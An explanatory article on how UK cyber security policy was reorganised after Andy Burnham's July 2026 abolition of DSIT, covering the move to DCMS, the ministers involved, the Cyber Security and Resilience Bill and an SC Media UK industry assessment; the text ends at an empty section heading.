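# UK cyber security policy after Andy Burnham's July 2026 cabinet and department changes

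## How was UK cyber security policy organised before July 2026?

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran most of the UK central government's policy on protecting computer systems, and the services that depend on them, against attack. DSIT was created in 2023 and also ran policy on artificial intelligence. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, abolished it. He moved cyber security policy to the culture department, now renamed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and cabinet. In its August article *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, the trade publication SC Magazine UK (also called SC Media UK) asked people in the industry what would follow. They expected disruption, and perhaps delay to a major cyber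 security bill then before Parliament, but no change of direction.

Cyber security in government involves three separate jobs. The first is making policy and law for the wider economy, which means deciding what a water company or a data centre must do to protect itself. The second is protecting the state's own systems, such as those that pay benefits. The third is supplying technical expertise, which includes helping victims during an attack. Responsibility for two of these jobs changed between 2023 and 2025.

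| Job | Before February 2023 | February 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and law for the economy | DCMS | DSIT | DSIT |
| Protecting government's own systems | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Government Digital Service, inside DSIT |
| Technical advice and incident response | National Cyber Security Centre | National Cyber Security Centre | National Cyber Security Centre |

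### Policy and law for the economy

Before DSIT existed, the culture department (DCMS), which then had "Digital" in its name, ran cyber security policy. On 7 February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT as one of four new departments, which Sunak (2023) tied to his government's priorities, including economic growth. Computer Weekly reported that DSIT took over technology policies previously split between DCMS and the business department. Its first secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, moved from DCMS. In a newsletter for the cyber security industry that month, DSIT (2023) said it was now responsible for cyber security policy. Burnham returned the policy to the culture department in July 2026, after nearly three and a half years.

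Creating or abolishing a ministry, or moving functions between ministries, is called a machinery of government change. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop writes that such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The costs she lists include new IT, the alignment of civil servants' salaries and a less visible loss of productivity. Dunlop was arguing against DSIT's abolition and regards its creation as a rare case of a well-planned change, but she concedes that the department struggled at first to influence the rest of government.

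DSIT's cyber security policy for the economy combined law with persuasion. The main law was the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require operators of essential services such as energy, water and hospitals to protect their systems. A separate regulator enforces them in each sector. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill), which would extend the rules to more kinds of company and give the regulators more power.

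Most companies fall outside the NIS Regulations, so DSIT could only try to persuade them to improve their security. In October 2025, ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250 share indices, asking them to treat cyber risk as a matter for the board, sign up for free warnings of attack, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security (DSIT, 2025). In the same December 2025 newsletter that described the letter, DSIT reported that organisations had earned 53,699 of these certificates over the year, 18% more than the year before. DSIT called the scheme highly effective because certificate holders were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, although firms that get certified may well have been more careful to begin with. DSIT also mentioned a forthcoming National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for defending the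 wider economy.

Several ministers shared the work. Liz Lloyd, who sits in the House of Lords as Baroness Lloyd of Effra, became minister for the digital economy on 11 September 2025 and led on cyber security. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, was responsible for the state's own systems. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI and online safety, also worked on the Bill and had visited Belfast to discuss it with Northern Irish firms. Murray opened the main Commons debate on the Bill on 6 January 2026. An MP asked which secretary of state would make the detailed regulations, given how many departments had an interest. Murray answered that it would be the secretary of state for DSIT, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, and added that the Cabinet Office also had a clear interest in resilience.

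### The government's own systems

DSIT took longer to gain responsibility for defending ministries and public bodies. For most of the period, this was the job of the Government Security Group, the part of the Cabinet Office that oversees protective security across government. The group's cyber director, Bella Powell, was one of three Cabinet Office officials who gave evidence on the subject in March 2025 to the Public Accounts Committee (2025), the committee of MPs that examines public spending.

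The committee was following up the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), which found that departments were still running at least 228 outdated, or "legacy", IT systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were. It also found that basic controls, such as listing equipment and monitoring networks for intruders, were poorly developed. In several departments, more than half the posts in the cyber security team were vacant.

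The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds government's online services, moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, but the security staff stayed behind. As a result, the people who built the government's technology and the people who secured it worked for different ministries for 11 months, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT takes on responsibility for government cybersecurity*. On 3 June 2025, the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved responsibility for government and public-sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, with immediate effect. Starmer (2025) explained in *Machinery of Government* that placing this expertise within GDS would improve policy and resilience. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, welcomed the transfer in *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber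 Security* as a step towards a more cohesive approach. The business department, however, kept responsibility for promoting cyber security exports.

DSIT held both cyber security policy for the economy and the defence of the state's own systems for only about 13 months before Burnham abolished it. Unlike cyber policy for business, GDS had never been part of the culture department, so it could not return there.

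The main product of those months was DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a new plan for the public sector published on the day of the Commons debate. A 2022 strategy had promised that every government organisation would withstand known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, but the plan opened by admitting that this was not achievable. DSIT estimated that 28% of the government's technology was legacy and called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high". The plan called for stronger central direction, with over £210 million for a new Government Cyber Unit inside DSIT. The unit was to set targets and standards and launch a civil service cyber security profession by April 2027. Departments were to be carrying out their own costed improvement plans by April 2029.

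Under the plan, each department's most senior official remained personally accountable for cyber risk in that department and in the public bodies and sectors under it. The health department, for example, answers for the NHS. The plan made the permanent secretary of DSIT, the ministry's top civil servant, responsible for risks too large for any one organisation, such as an attack by a hostile state, a flaw that many systems share, or dependence on a single big supplier. That official would chair a group to hold the other departments to account, while the Government Cyber Unit did the daily work. The Cabinet Office kept its Government Security Group for protective security in general. The central role in the plan was therefore tied to a post in DSIT, and Burnham abolished that ministry six months later.

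The plan did not have the force of law. Murray told MPs that the government would hold departments to standards equivalent to those in the Bill, and that it "should not need to legislate for themselves". An MP who had served in the previous government was unconvinced. He said that in his experience ministers talk about cyber security until other priorities overtake it, and that a legal duty forces them to keep thinking about it. The defence think tank RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026) suggested that the plan's timing was partly meant to soften criticism on this point, because the European Union's equivalent law does cover the public sector. The objection has some weight, because a plan that rests on administrative authority depends more on the standing of the ministry behind it than a statutory duty would.

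### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cyber security. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and was never part of DSIT. The year to August 2026 is its tenth (NCSC, 2026). It assesses threats, publishes guidance and coordinates the response to most of the worst incidents, but it does not write laws. Its work overlapped with that of the ministries in several areas. It helped DSIT's ministers write to small businesses about cyber attacks, and it jointly sponsored the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a team within the Government Cyber Unit that organises the response when an attack or a newly found flaw affects several departments.

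The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Models that can find and exploit software flaws concern both AISI and the NCSC, but AISI does not defend networks or help run the NIS Regulations. Until July 2026 AISI was part of DSIT, alongside the officials who wrote cyber security policy and those who protected government systems.

### The scale of the threat

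Ministers quote the NCSC's yearly count of "nationally significant" incidents more than any other figure. Murray told MPs that the term means incidents that seriously disrupted central government or critical public services. In June 2024, for example, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for the NHS, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files. London hospitals had to delay 11,000 appointments as a result.

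In the year to August 2024, the NCSC managed 430 incidents and rated 89 of them nationally significant. The next year it managed 429, but 204 were nationally significant, the highest number on record according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Murray used that figure to make the case for the Bill. The number then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, out of 337 incidents in which the NCSC gave support, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026).

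Reports to the NCSC rose from 1,727 to 1,831 over the same two years, so the drop is not good evidence that the danger had passed. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne. He said that in the year to May 2026 the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that about three quarters had links to states. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne warned in November 2026 of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He said AI now makes it possible to find and exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. Burnham's changes can have had little to do with the drop, since at least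 ten of the twelve months came before them.

The cost to the economy is harder to measure. Ministers and the NCSC both use an estimate of £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of national output. Research that DSIT published alongside the Bill produced this figure by putting the average cost of a significant attack on a single business at almost £195,000 and scaling that up to the whole country. The accuracy of the total therefore depends on the estimate of how many such attacks take place.

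## Which department took over cyber security, and which ministers are in charge?

Cyber security policy moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Lisa Nandy is its secretary of state, and Liz Lloyd, who led on cyber security at DSIT, still leads on it at DCMS. The department is now responsible for both the cyber security rules for companies and the protection of the government's own systems. The NCSC stayed in GCHQ. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and AISI, so AISI is no longer in the same department as the officials who write cyber security policy.

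### How the government divided DSIT's work

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. The next day Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, told Parliament in a written statement that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. On 22 July the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, with more detail about where each function would go. An update on 27 July changed only the business department's abbreviation, from DBIST to BIST.

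The fact sheet is the main official account of the changes, but it does not contain the word "cyber". Its passage on DCMS covers telecoms, media, online safety and GDS. Readers could have guessed that the defence of government systems would move with GDS, which had housed that work since June 2025. Nothing in the fact sheet indicated where cyber security policy for the wider economy would go.

The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy, reappoints minister despite scrapping ministry* (2026) reported that week that cyber policy had gone to DCMS, but official confirmation took longer. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported on 6 August that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science, innovation and technology committee, had written to the heads of the three ministries inheriting DSIT's work. The press had published a list of where each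 DSIT team would go, but ministers had not confirmed it or announced their own portfolios. Onwurah said this concerned her committee and the thousands of civil servants affected.

The clearest confirmation came in a newsletter that DCMS (2026) published for the cyber security industry on 15 September. Rod Latham, the director of cyber security, wrote that his team had moved into the new department, and the newsletter added that the team had brought its people and funding. GOV.UK, the government's website, still listed the newsletter under DSIT.

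The table below shows the main transfers. The last column lists the head of each ministry and any junior minister with a matching brief.

| Function | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security policy for the economy | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy; Liz Lloyd |
| Public-sector cyber security | DSIT, within GDS | DCMS | Lisa Nandy; Liz Lloyd |
| Government Digital Service (GDS) | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |
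| Telecoms | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy; Liz Lloyd for radio spectrum |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS | Lisa Nandy |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh; Kanishka Narayan |
| Public-sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh; Kanishka Narayan |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh; Kanishka Narayan |
| Science | DSIT | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds |
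| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds |

The Institute for Government describes most of this as a return to the arrangements before DSIT. That is true of telecoms and of cyber security policy for the economy, but not of GDS or public-sector cyber security, which DSIT took over from the Cabinet Office. DCMS therefore has past experience of persuading and regulating companies, but none of making other departments secure their computers.

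Two of the transfers, the Investment Security Unit and digital identity policy, came from the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT. The unit administers the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government block or set conditions on company takeovers that threaten national security. Digital identity policy was in the Cabinet Office, although the minister responsible for digital ID had been at DSIT. Burnham scrapped the planned national digital ID scheme in his first week and put the money towards a tax cut on energy bills.

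The fact sheet does not mention the NCSC, and the agency's intended role in the new law has not changed. In January, ministers told MPs that companies would have to report serious incidents to both their regulator and the NCSC. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the same arrangement in late November.

At first, it was unclear which department would sponsor the office of the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). Under the Bill, the commissioner would receive incident reports from digital service providers and from managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organisations and have access to their networks.

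### Where AI policy went

Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines his staff in London and Manchester with the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve him and the cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, leads it, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Penketh's account for BCS, the professional body for IT. The new office contains an AI Taskforce, which is to drive the government's overall AI strategy with support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office also leads the use of AI across the civil service and runs AISI.

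Some AI work went to departments outside the centre. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cites GDS co-founder Tom Loosemore as saying that DCMS would oversee the government's AI incubator. The business department would handle AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies. If Loosemore is right, the ministry that leads on AI in the civil service does not run the incubator. Ball also thought it unclear how much of this work the AI minister would oversee day to day.

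### The government's reasons

Baroness Smith's statement gave a general argument for breaking up DSIT. She wrote that technology and innovation are not separate sectors but "the foundation of all future industry, culture, and public service delivery". The government would therefore place each function where it could do most for growth and for its social aims. Ball read this as an attempt to spread science and technology policy across government to stop it becoming isolated in one department.

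The fact sheet gave more specific reasons for some of the transfers. The government put AI at the centre because it wanted faster adoption in the civil service and a single team to pursue growth and better public services. It combined telecoms, media and online safety in DCMS because the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had disappeared, and it cited "the inseparable nature of culture and technology" to justify the wider department. It combined science with business so that one ministry could support a company from basic research to expansion.

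None of these reasons is about cyber security. When The Record asked about it, a government spokesperson replied that "Cybersecurity is an essential part of our daily lives", promoted the Bill, and repeated the general argument about technology. Latham came closest to a specific reason when he wrote in the September newsletter that people's experiences of digital services, culture, sport and media increasingly overlap, and that many of them rely on technology his team's work underpins. The same could be said of banking or hospitals, so this hardly explains why the culture department should be responsible.

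A more practical explanation is that cyber security moved to DCMS to stay with related work. Telecoms and GDS were both going there, and the officials who protect government systems already worked inside GDS. Sending cyber policy for the economy to BIST or the Cabinet Office would have split cyber security between two ministries again, only 13 months after Starmer had united it in one. The government has not given this as its reason, but it fits the result. DCMS's *About us* calls the department "the digital centre of government" and includes stronger cyber resilience and national security among its aims.

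### The ministers

A secretary of state heads a British ministry and sits in the cabinet. Ministers of state rank next, followed by parliamentary under-secretaries. Early reports disagreed about who was in charge of DCMS. Privacy Laws & Business said Ian Murray, a minister of state, led the department. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), names Nandy as secretary of state, with Murray below her. Mann (2026) had reported the same on 21 July in *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put*, adding that Nandy had stayed in post despite talk of a promotion.

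Nandy was already culture secretary and stayed in post as her department expanded. Before July, Murray held posts at both DSIT and the culture department, where he was minister for the creative industries, media and arts. The appointments list gives his new rank but not his policy responsibilities.

Lloyd is Minister for Space, Cyber and Regulatory Reform. She has been a parliamentary under-secretary at BIST since 22 July and at DCMS since 23 July. According to her government profile, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, her DCMS portfolio consists of "National Cyber Security", "Government Cyber Security" and spectrum, the radio frequencies that phone networks and broadcasters use. Her cyber brief has widened to cover the government as well as the economy. At DSIT, Murray was responsible for the state's own systems.

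Otherwise, her job has moved away from technology. Her former post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)*, covered telecoms as a whole, economic security, and digital inclusion and skills. In their place, she has gained business subjects at BIST, including corporate governance, insolvency and regulation. She also oversees Companies House, which keeps the national register of companies, and the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors.

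Narayan gained the most. Burnham promoted him from parliamentary under-secretary to minister of state for AI, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST. He can attend cabinet but is not a full member. He ranks below Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, who runs the Cabinet Office, and Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state at BIST.

Until July, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, represented both AI and cyber security in cabinet. She left the government, and Burnham did not replace her. AI now has a specialist minister who attends cabinet. Lloyd, the specialist minister for cyber security, does not attend, and Nandy represents the subject there along with broadcasting, sport, the arts and online safety.

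### Who handles the Bill in the Commons?

Before the reorganisation, Kendall formally sponsored the Bill, while two of her junior ministers, Murray and Narayan, did most of the work in the Commons. Murray opened the main debate in January and Narayan closed it, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026). Narayan then represented the government when a committee of MPs examined the text, answering questions on topics including small firms' obligations, the role of regulators and the risk from AI agents.

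By the time Burnham took office, the Bill had reached the Lords, where Lloyd was in charge of it. It returned to the Commons on 24 November, when MPs considered the Lords' changes. The Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December.

DCMS is now responsible for the Bill in the Commons, so Nandy answers for it. Lloyd cannot present it there because she is a peer, and only MPs may speak in the chamber. Narayan knows the text best among the ministers who are MPs, but he works for other ministries. Murray is the natural choice, since he introduced the Bill to MPs in January and belongs to the right department. However, his appointment as a minister of state did not alone give him the task, and DCMS has other junior ministers in the Commons, including Stephanie Peacock and Vicky Foxcroft.

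### What continuity preserves

Lloyd's reappointment was not certain. She had been close to Starmer and had worked as his director of policy delivery, and Burnham removed many of Starmer's allies from the government. The Record pointed to a practical reason for keeping her. The Bill had just passed its second reading in the Lords, the debate on its general principles, with support from several parties, and line-by-line scrutiny was about six weeks away. A new minister would have had to learn a long technical bill over the summer and defend it to peers who already knew it.

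Continuity among the officials probably matters as much. Ministers decide policy, but Latham's team drafts the guidance, talks to regulators and companies, and will have to write most of the detailed rules under the new law. The team moved to DCMS with the same director and budget. Whitehall sources told The Record that DCMS's permanent secretary, Susannah Storey, has extensive experience of cyber issues, but that staff would still need support from ministers.

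Keeping the same minister also tends to preserve earlier decisions, including contested ones. Lloyd was in charge when the government moved to weaken protections it had proposed for telecoms networks in response to Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign. Telecoms companies had lobbied against the protections, citing cost and practicality.

Some of the people above Lloyd and Latham did change. Emran Mian, the permanent secretary of DSIT, lost his department. By 4 August, Storey had replaced him as head of the government's digital and data profession, the civil servants who work in technology (Markson, 2026, *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession*). Mian's post also carried the central role in the Government Cyber Action Plan, which was to hold other departments to account. Storey is the obvious successor in that role because her ministry now contains GDS and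 the minister for government cyber security.

It is unclear whether she can make other departments comply. Ball called the culture department "traditionally a minnow" with little political clout, and argued that GDS succeeded in its early years because it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could force reluctant departments to cooperate. GDS had already lost that backing when it moved to DSIT in 2024. Burnham could have restored it by returning GDS to the Cabinet Office, where he sent AI adoption, but he did not.

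Burnham also could not preserve the attention that cyber security gets from the top of its ministry. DCMS has to renew the BBC's charter, which sets out how the broadcaster is run and funded, and take a proposed ban on social media for teenagers through Parliament. Both are likely to interest voters more than the security duties of data centres. Lloyd's own time has changed less. She now divides it between two ministries, but for most of her time at DSIT she was also a business minister and a government whip.

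## What did SC Media UK's August 2026 assessment expect?

The five people Kate O'Flaherty interviewed for SC Magazine UK expected Burnham's changes to disrupt cyber security policy temporarily but not to change its direction. They worried that cyber security would lose prominence in DCMS, that AI and cyber policy would become less coordinated, that businesses would not know which department to deal with, and that the Bill would be delayed. They also saw some benefits, and they advised companies to keep preparing for the new rules.

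| Speaker | Position | Employer's business | Main expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie Akhtar | Chief executive and co-founder, CyberSmart | Security software for smaller firms | Disruption, with the Bill's detailed rules at risk of arriving late |
| Grace Carter | Government affairs counsel, Elastic | Search and security software | Less prominence for cyber security, more influence for AISI |
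| Jake Taylor | Head of government, Filigran | Software for tracking cyber threats | Either a shrewd move or a new complication |
| Yogesh Agarwal | Chief executive, RightCue | Consultancy | Less joined-up policy and confusion for businesses |
| Jonathan Wright | Partner, Hunton Andrews Kurth | Law firm | Same direction, different timing |

O'Flaherty interviewed five people and does not explain how she chose them. She quotes nobody from the government or a regulator, so her statement that "experts agree" covers these five at most. Four of them work for companies that sell security products or advice, and the fifth is a lawyer. All of their firms can gain when companies spend money preparing for regulation, which is a reason to discount their advice to keep preparing. It is less of a reason to discount their warnings of delay, since a late law would probably not help their sales.

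### Cyber security could lose prominence

Burnham put AI in the Cabinet Office, which Carter read as a sign that the government treats it as "a cross-government concern". But he put cyber security in a department where, she said, it "doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit". She found the contrast "hard to ignore" while the Bill was still going through Parliament.

Her argument from the name is weak, because DSIT's name did not mention cyber security either. Her argument from the remit is better, because DSIT's secretary of state dealt mostly with science and technology, while Nandy is also responsible for sport, the arts and the BBC. The Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec), a professional body, shared this concern and warned in *Why cyber must remain at the heart of government* that cyber security might have to compete for attention with a broader range of priorities.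 It pointed to a case from the week Burnham took office, when a court sentenced two people associated with the Scattered Spider crime group for their part in the 2024 attack on Transport for London. That attack exposed sensitive data and cost tens of millions of pounds to put right.

Taylor called the move to DCMS "intriguing" but did not commit to a forecast. He said it might prove "strategically astute" or might add a layer of complexity while threats keep evolving.

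### AI policy and cyber policy could drift apart

Agarwal gave the technical reason for keeping AI and cyber security together. Each AI system an organisation installs gives attackers a new target, and AI depends on cyber security to protect its data, its models and the computers it runs on. If different parts of government are responsible for the two, he said, regulation, guidance and accountability may become less coordinated. Carter asked what the split would mean for AISI and the NCSC, which in her view depend on close collaboration to work well.

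Agarwal also complained that Burnham had split "a well-formed function into three separate departments". That is true of DSIT as a whole, but cyber security policy moved to DCMS intact. The NCSC, as part of GCHQ, already worked with AISI across a departmental boundary before July, so the only new divide is between AISI and the cyber security officials now at DCMS.

Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow whom Penketh quotes, listed disruption to AI governance among the things to avoid. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports that Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, feared that work on AI regulation would lose momentum. Neither discussed how AI policy connects to cyber security, so they support Agarwal and Carter only indirectly.

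### Businesses might not know whom to deal with

Agarwal said businesses need to know "who owns cyber policy", who is responsible for the coming regulation and which department to talk to. He thought they might otherwise delay preparing or receive mixed messages.

This was the complaint other organisations shared most widely. CIISec wrote that under DSIT, people outside government "knew where leadership sat". In an open letter to Burnham, techUK and the Startup Coalition praised DSIT as "a single front door" for their industry, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. In the week of the changes, for example, BCS was launching a government-backed group to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession, and Penketh wrote that BCS was still waiting for official confirmation of where the group would sit.

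The worry was reasonable in August, weeks before the DCMS newsletter confirmed the move. But the team kept its director and staff, so a company that already dealt with them could keep talking to the same people. A longer-lasting complication is that a company that needs answers on both AI and cyber security now has to approach at least two ministries.

### The Bill could slip

Carter called the Bill the most significant cyber policy the UK has in progress. She said reorganisations of this size have caused delays before, because ministers need time to settle their priorities and officials change jobs. Companies waiting to learn which incidents they must report, or whether the law will cover them, should plan for that uncertainty. Her reasoning only partly applies here, since Lloyd and the cyber security team kept their responsibilities.

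Akhtar was more precise, saying that Parliament could pass the Bill on schedule and the law could still take effect late if the government fell behind with consultations, guidance and secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers given by an Act. The Bill leaves much to these rules. In a briefing to Parliament before the reorganisation, techUK had asked the government to bring forward its consultation on the rules, then expected in summer 2026, because there would be so much to review.

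Akhtar was responding to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which warned in *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’* that the changes could delay a programme already due to run into 2029. He called the concern "credible". O'Flaherty cites the firm's article, and both articles misname DSIT, writing "Industry" instead of "Innovation". She probably relied on the firm's article for more than the warning, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence of a coming delay.

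None of the five said how long a delay might last or how likely it was. Almost any delay would therefore be consistent with their comments, and a Bill that was on time would not clearly contradict them, because Akhtar allowed for that possibility.

### Why they did not expect a change of direction

Akhtar said the main risk was "disruption" rather than "a deliberate change of policy". Wright also thought the reorganisation was unlikely to change the direction of UK cyber regulation, though it might affect its timing and practicalities. He was more interested in what would happen after the Bill became law. He said companies should consider how the government will divide policy, oversight and enforcement between departments, regulators and agencies.

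O'Flaherty reports little reasoning behind this confidence, but the reasons are easy to infer. Burnham leads the same party as Starmer, whose government introduced the Bill, and the Bill had already passed the Commons and won support from several parties in the Lords. A new government that wanted a different policy would have had to dismantle nearly finished legislation.

### What could improve

Akhtar read the new structure as a sign that Burnham sees technology as something that better public services, a growing industry and the country's resilience all depend on, rather than as a separate subject. That is close to the government's own explanation. Carter was less sure that the changes had a single logic, saying that abolishing DSIT and dividing its work "tell different stories about prioritisation".

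Taylor saw a logical argument for moving cyber security together with GDS. He said DCMS already helps shape the digital economy, telecoms and much of the country's critical infrastructure, and that putting cyber security beside the sectors people rely on every day could lead to a more integrated approach to protecting them. However, telecoms policy only returned to the department from DSIT in the same reorganisation. His argument works for telecoms but not for energy, water or hospitals, which are the responsibility of other ministries.

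CIISec made a different case for DCMS. It wrote that digital policy increasingly overlaps with online safety, communications, media and public services, so a department that handles all of them may coordinate better. This could help with disinformation or online fraud, but it is less relevant to protecting power stations from hackers.

Carter thought the Cabinet Office would give AISI more direct influence over decisions across government. She said industry would also benefit if this led to faster and more consistent guidance on AI security for the public sector. Mitchell, of BCS, welcomed the cabinet-level AI minister as "overdue", and CIISec agreed that AI deserved close ministerial attention, but nobody claimed that cyber security itself would gain influence at the centre of government.

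### Did John Healey's appointment bring more money?

Carter also expected cyber security to benefit from the new chancellor, John Healey, who controls public spending. She described him as a longstanding advocate of defence investment who "now has the means to act on that ambition".

Healey's record supports the description. He resigned as defence secretary on 11 June 2026, complaining that the government would not spend enough on the military at a time of "rising threats" (Lawless and Kirka, 2026, *UK defense secretary abruptly resigns, saying government won't spend enough on military*). He was Burnham's first cabinet appointment (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Burnham's Cabinet*). But wanting larger armed forces does not necessarily mean wanting a larger budget for civilian cyber security, and Carter offered no evidence that Healey wanted one.

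Money did follow. On 24 October, four days before Healey's first Budget, the government announced £130 million for cyber defence in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It has two parts:

- £60 million goes to a National Cyber Shield, which is to defend the country with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. The government will also plan a "sandbox", a scheme for trying out such tools under regulators' supervision.
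- £70 million goes to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

AISI received a further £120 million. The NCSC is also due to get a centre in Manchester to train government specialists in AI and cyber security, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026).

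The same announcement included £165 million for using AI against biological threats, more than the £130 million for cyber defence. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put Healey's total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, so cyber defence made up less than a fifth of it.

It is doubtful that much of this was Healey's doing. The NCSC had made its Cyber Shield plan public by 8 July (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). Starmer was still prime minister then, and Healey was out of government. Starmer's ministers had also announced £90 million for cyber resilience that spring, according to DSIT's May newsletter. The two sums may cover different periods, so comparing them does not show that spending rose under Healey.

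Recent security problems also gave the government reason to spend. In the week before the announcement, flaws in the web programming language PHP, known as PHP2Shell, had forced government websites across Europe offline. According to Stan, Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector. Even a chancellor with no interest in defence might well have funded cyber security that week. Carter was right that Healey's Treasury would fund it, but there is little evidence that Healey's views on defence were the reason.

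The effect of the money will take longer to judge. Stan noted that HM Treasury gave no date for deploying the tools and did not explain how far they would act without human oversight. Galbraith (2026) argued in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the two programmes depends on how well the government carries them out as well as on the technology.

### How professional and trade bodies differed

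techUK was the most hostile. Its letter with the Startup Coalition called the abolition of DSIT "the wrong change at the wrong time" and "a terrible signal" to a sector growing at 10% a year.

The letter does not mention cyber security, so it needs careful reading as a comment on that subject. According to The Stack (2026), the two bodies published it on the Saturday before Burnham took office. They were reacting to press reports suggesting that technology policy would go to an enlarged business department, which ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped* describes. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, feared that "British tech" would be "competing with British steel for attention" and that the reorganisation would waste six months. Cyber security went to DCMS instead, where it competes with broadcasting rather than steel.

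Tim Flagg, chief executive of another trade body, UKAI, took a milder view before the decision. He told ITPro that rethinking the department might even signal greater ambition for AI, perhaps by placing it at the heart of the Cabinet Office, where Burnham later put AI strategy. Flagg thought the real danger was "the distraction and the delay". Akhtar's conclusion was similar, although Flagg was talking about AI.

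CIISec and BCS accepted that governments reorganise departments and focused on what the changes would need to succeed. CIISec said they would need a strong voice for cyber security at the centre of government and a coherent approach to skills and professional standards. It accredits security professionals, so it has an interest in how skills and standards are handled. Mitchell said that dividing DSIT's work could succeed if the government made AI auditing a proper profession and kept science from becoming "a junior partner". Penketh's article for BCS contains almost nothing on cyber security.

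The responses differed partly because techUK was trying to stop the change, while CIISec, BCS and O'Flaherty's interviewees were commenting after Burnham had made it. Not all later comments were milder, though. Tom Hollywood of the consultancy DGA Group wrote that the industry could hardly see the reorganisation as anything but a sign that technology "is being deprioritised". He expected slower policymaking and less concentrated expertise, according to Computer Weekly. O'Flaherty's interviewees would have recognised most of his worries, but they drew a calmer conclusion.

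### Advice to companies

Agarwal said political change "may affect timing and ownership, but it shouldn't delay preparation". He recommended that companies keep strengthening their defences, watch their suppliers more closely and manage AI risk and cyber risk together. Carter advised companies to "engage early" with consultations, regulators and industry bodies, because those that contribute while the rules are unfinished will understand them better when they become compulsory.

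The advice is sound even if the speakers stand to gain from it, because better backups or stricter supplier checks are useful whether the law arrives in one year or three. Carter's suggestion was harder to act on in August, when ministers had not yet published their responsibilities. An established industry body was probably the easiest route for a company that did not know which office to write to.

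### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

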